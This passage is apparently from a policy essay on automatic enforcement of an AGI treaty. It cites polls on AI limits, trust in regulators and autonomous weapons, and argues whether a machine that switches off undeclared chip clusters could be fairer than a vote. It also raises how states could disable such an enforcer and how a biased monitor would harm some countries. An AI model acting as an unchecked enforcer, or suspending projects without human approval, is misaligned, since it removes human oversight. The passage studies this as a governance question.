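Control AI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for limits. The institute's 64% also combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. In a November 2026 NBC exit poll, more than half of US voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The question combined AI with data centres, which some voters may dislike for their electricity use.

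The closest evidence on international enforcement is a 2024 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which gave about 3,600 registered US voters arguments for and against several proposals. Roughly three-quarters favoured an international agency that could inspect large AI projects, which fits a detection-only design.

People may still object to whoever runs the agency. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The MIRI draft would put the United States and China, the two less trusted powers, in charge. Pew didn't ask about a treaty, though, and people might trust the two rivals more if each had to check the other.

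In the winter of 2020–21, Ipsos asked about 19,000 adults in 28 countries how they felt about "the use of autonomous weapons in war", after explaining that these weapons choose and attack targets without human intervention. Sixty-one percent were opposed. The question was about weapons of war, so the result is weak evidence of attitudes to a machine that only switches off chips. None of these polls included a question about whether an AI should be allowed to stop a suspected AGI project without human approval.

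### Whether a fixed rule could be fairer than a vote

A small state could reasonably see automatic enforcement as more legitimate than a decision by the UN Security Council, where only the five permanent members can veto penalties against themselves and their allies. A rule that automatically suspended every undeclared cluster above 16 H100s would apply to an American company and a Chinese ministry alike. States would also agree to the rule before they knew whose data centre it would stop, which would give them a reason to make it fair.

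The argument that automatic enforcement treats every state equally is strong for a rule whose condition anyone can check, such as whether a licence has expired. It is much weaker if the machine has to judge what the chips are doing, because a monitor biased against some countries' data centres would expose those countries to a greater risk of error under the same rule. Powerful states would probably also write the rule, and could set its limits to suit the chips they already owned.

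A powerful state can also stop accepting an automatic rule. Since 1995, rulings in World Trade Organization disputes have taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them, so the loser can't veto a ruling. But the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 there haven't been enough to hear a case. A government that loses can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. States could similarly disable an automatic enforcer by refusing to fund it or approve its updates.

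In 2004, Buchanan and Keohane proposed a way to keep human judgement without leaving everything to a veto. A state planning to use preventive force would first have to present its evidence to other states and agree to an impartial review afterwards. If the review found the attack unjustified, the attacker would have to help pay for the damage. An AGI treaty could apply this to automatic suspensions by having members pay into a compensation fund in advance. The owner of a suspended cryptocurrency mine could then claim for lost working time without first proving which government was to blame.
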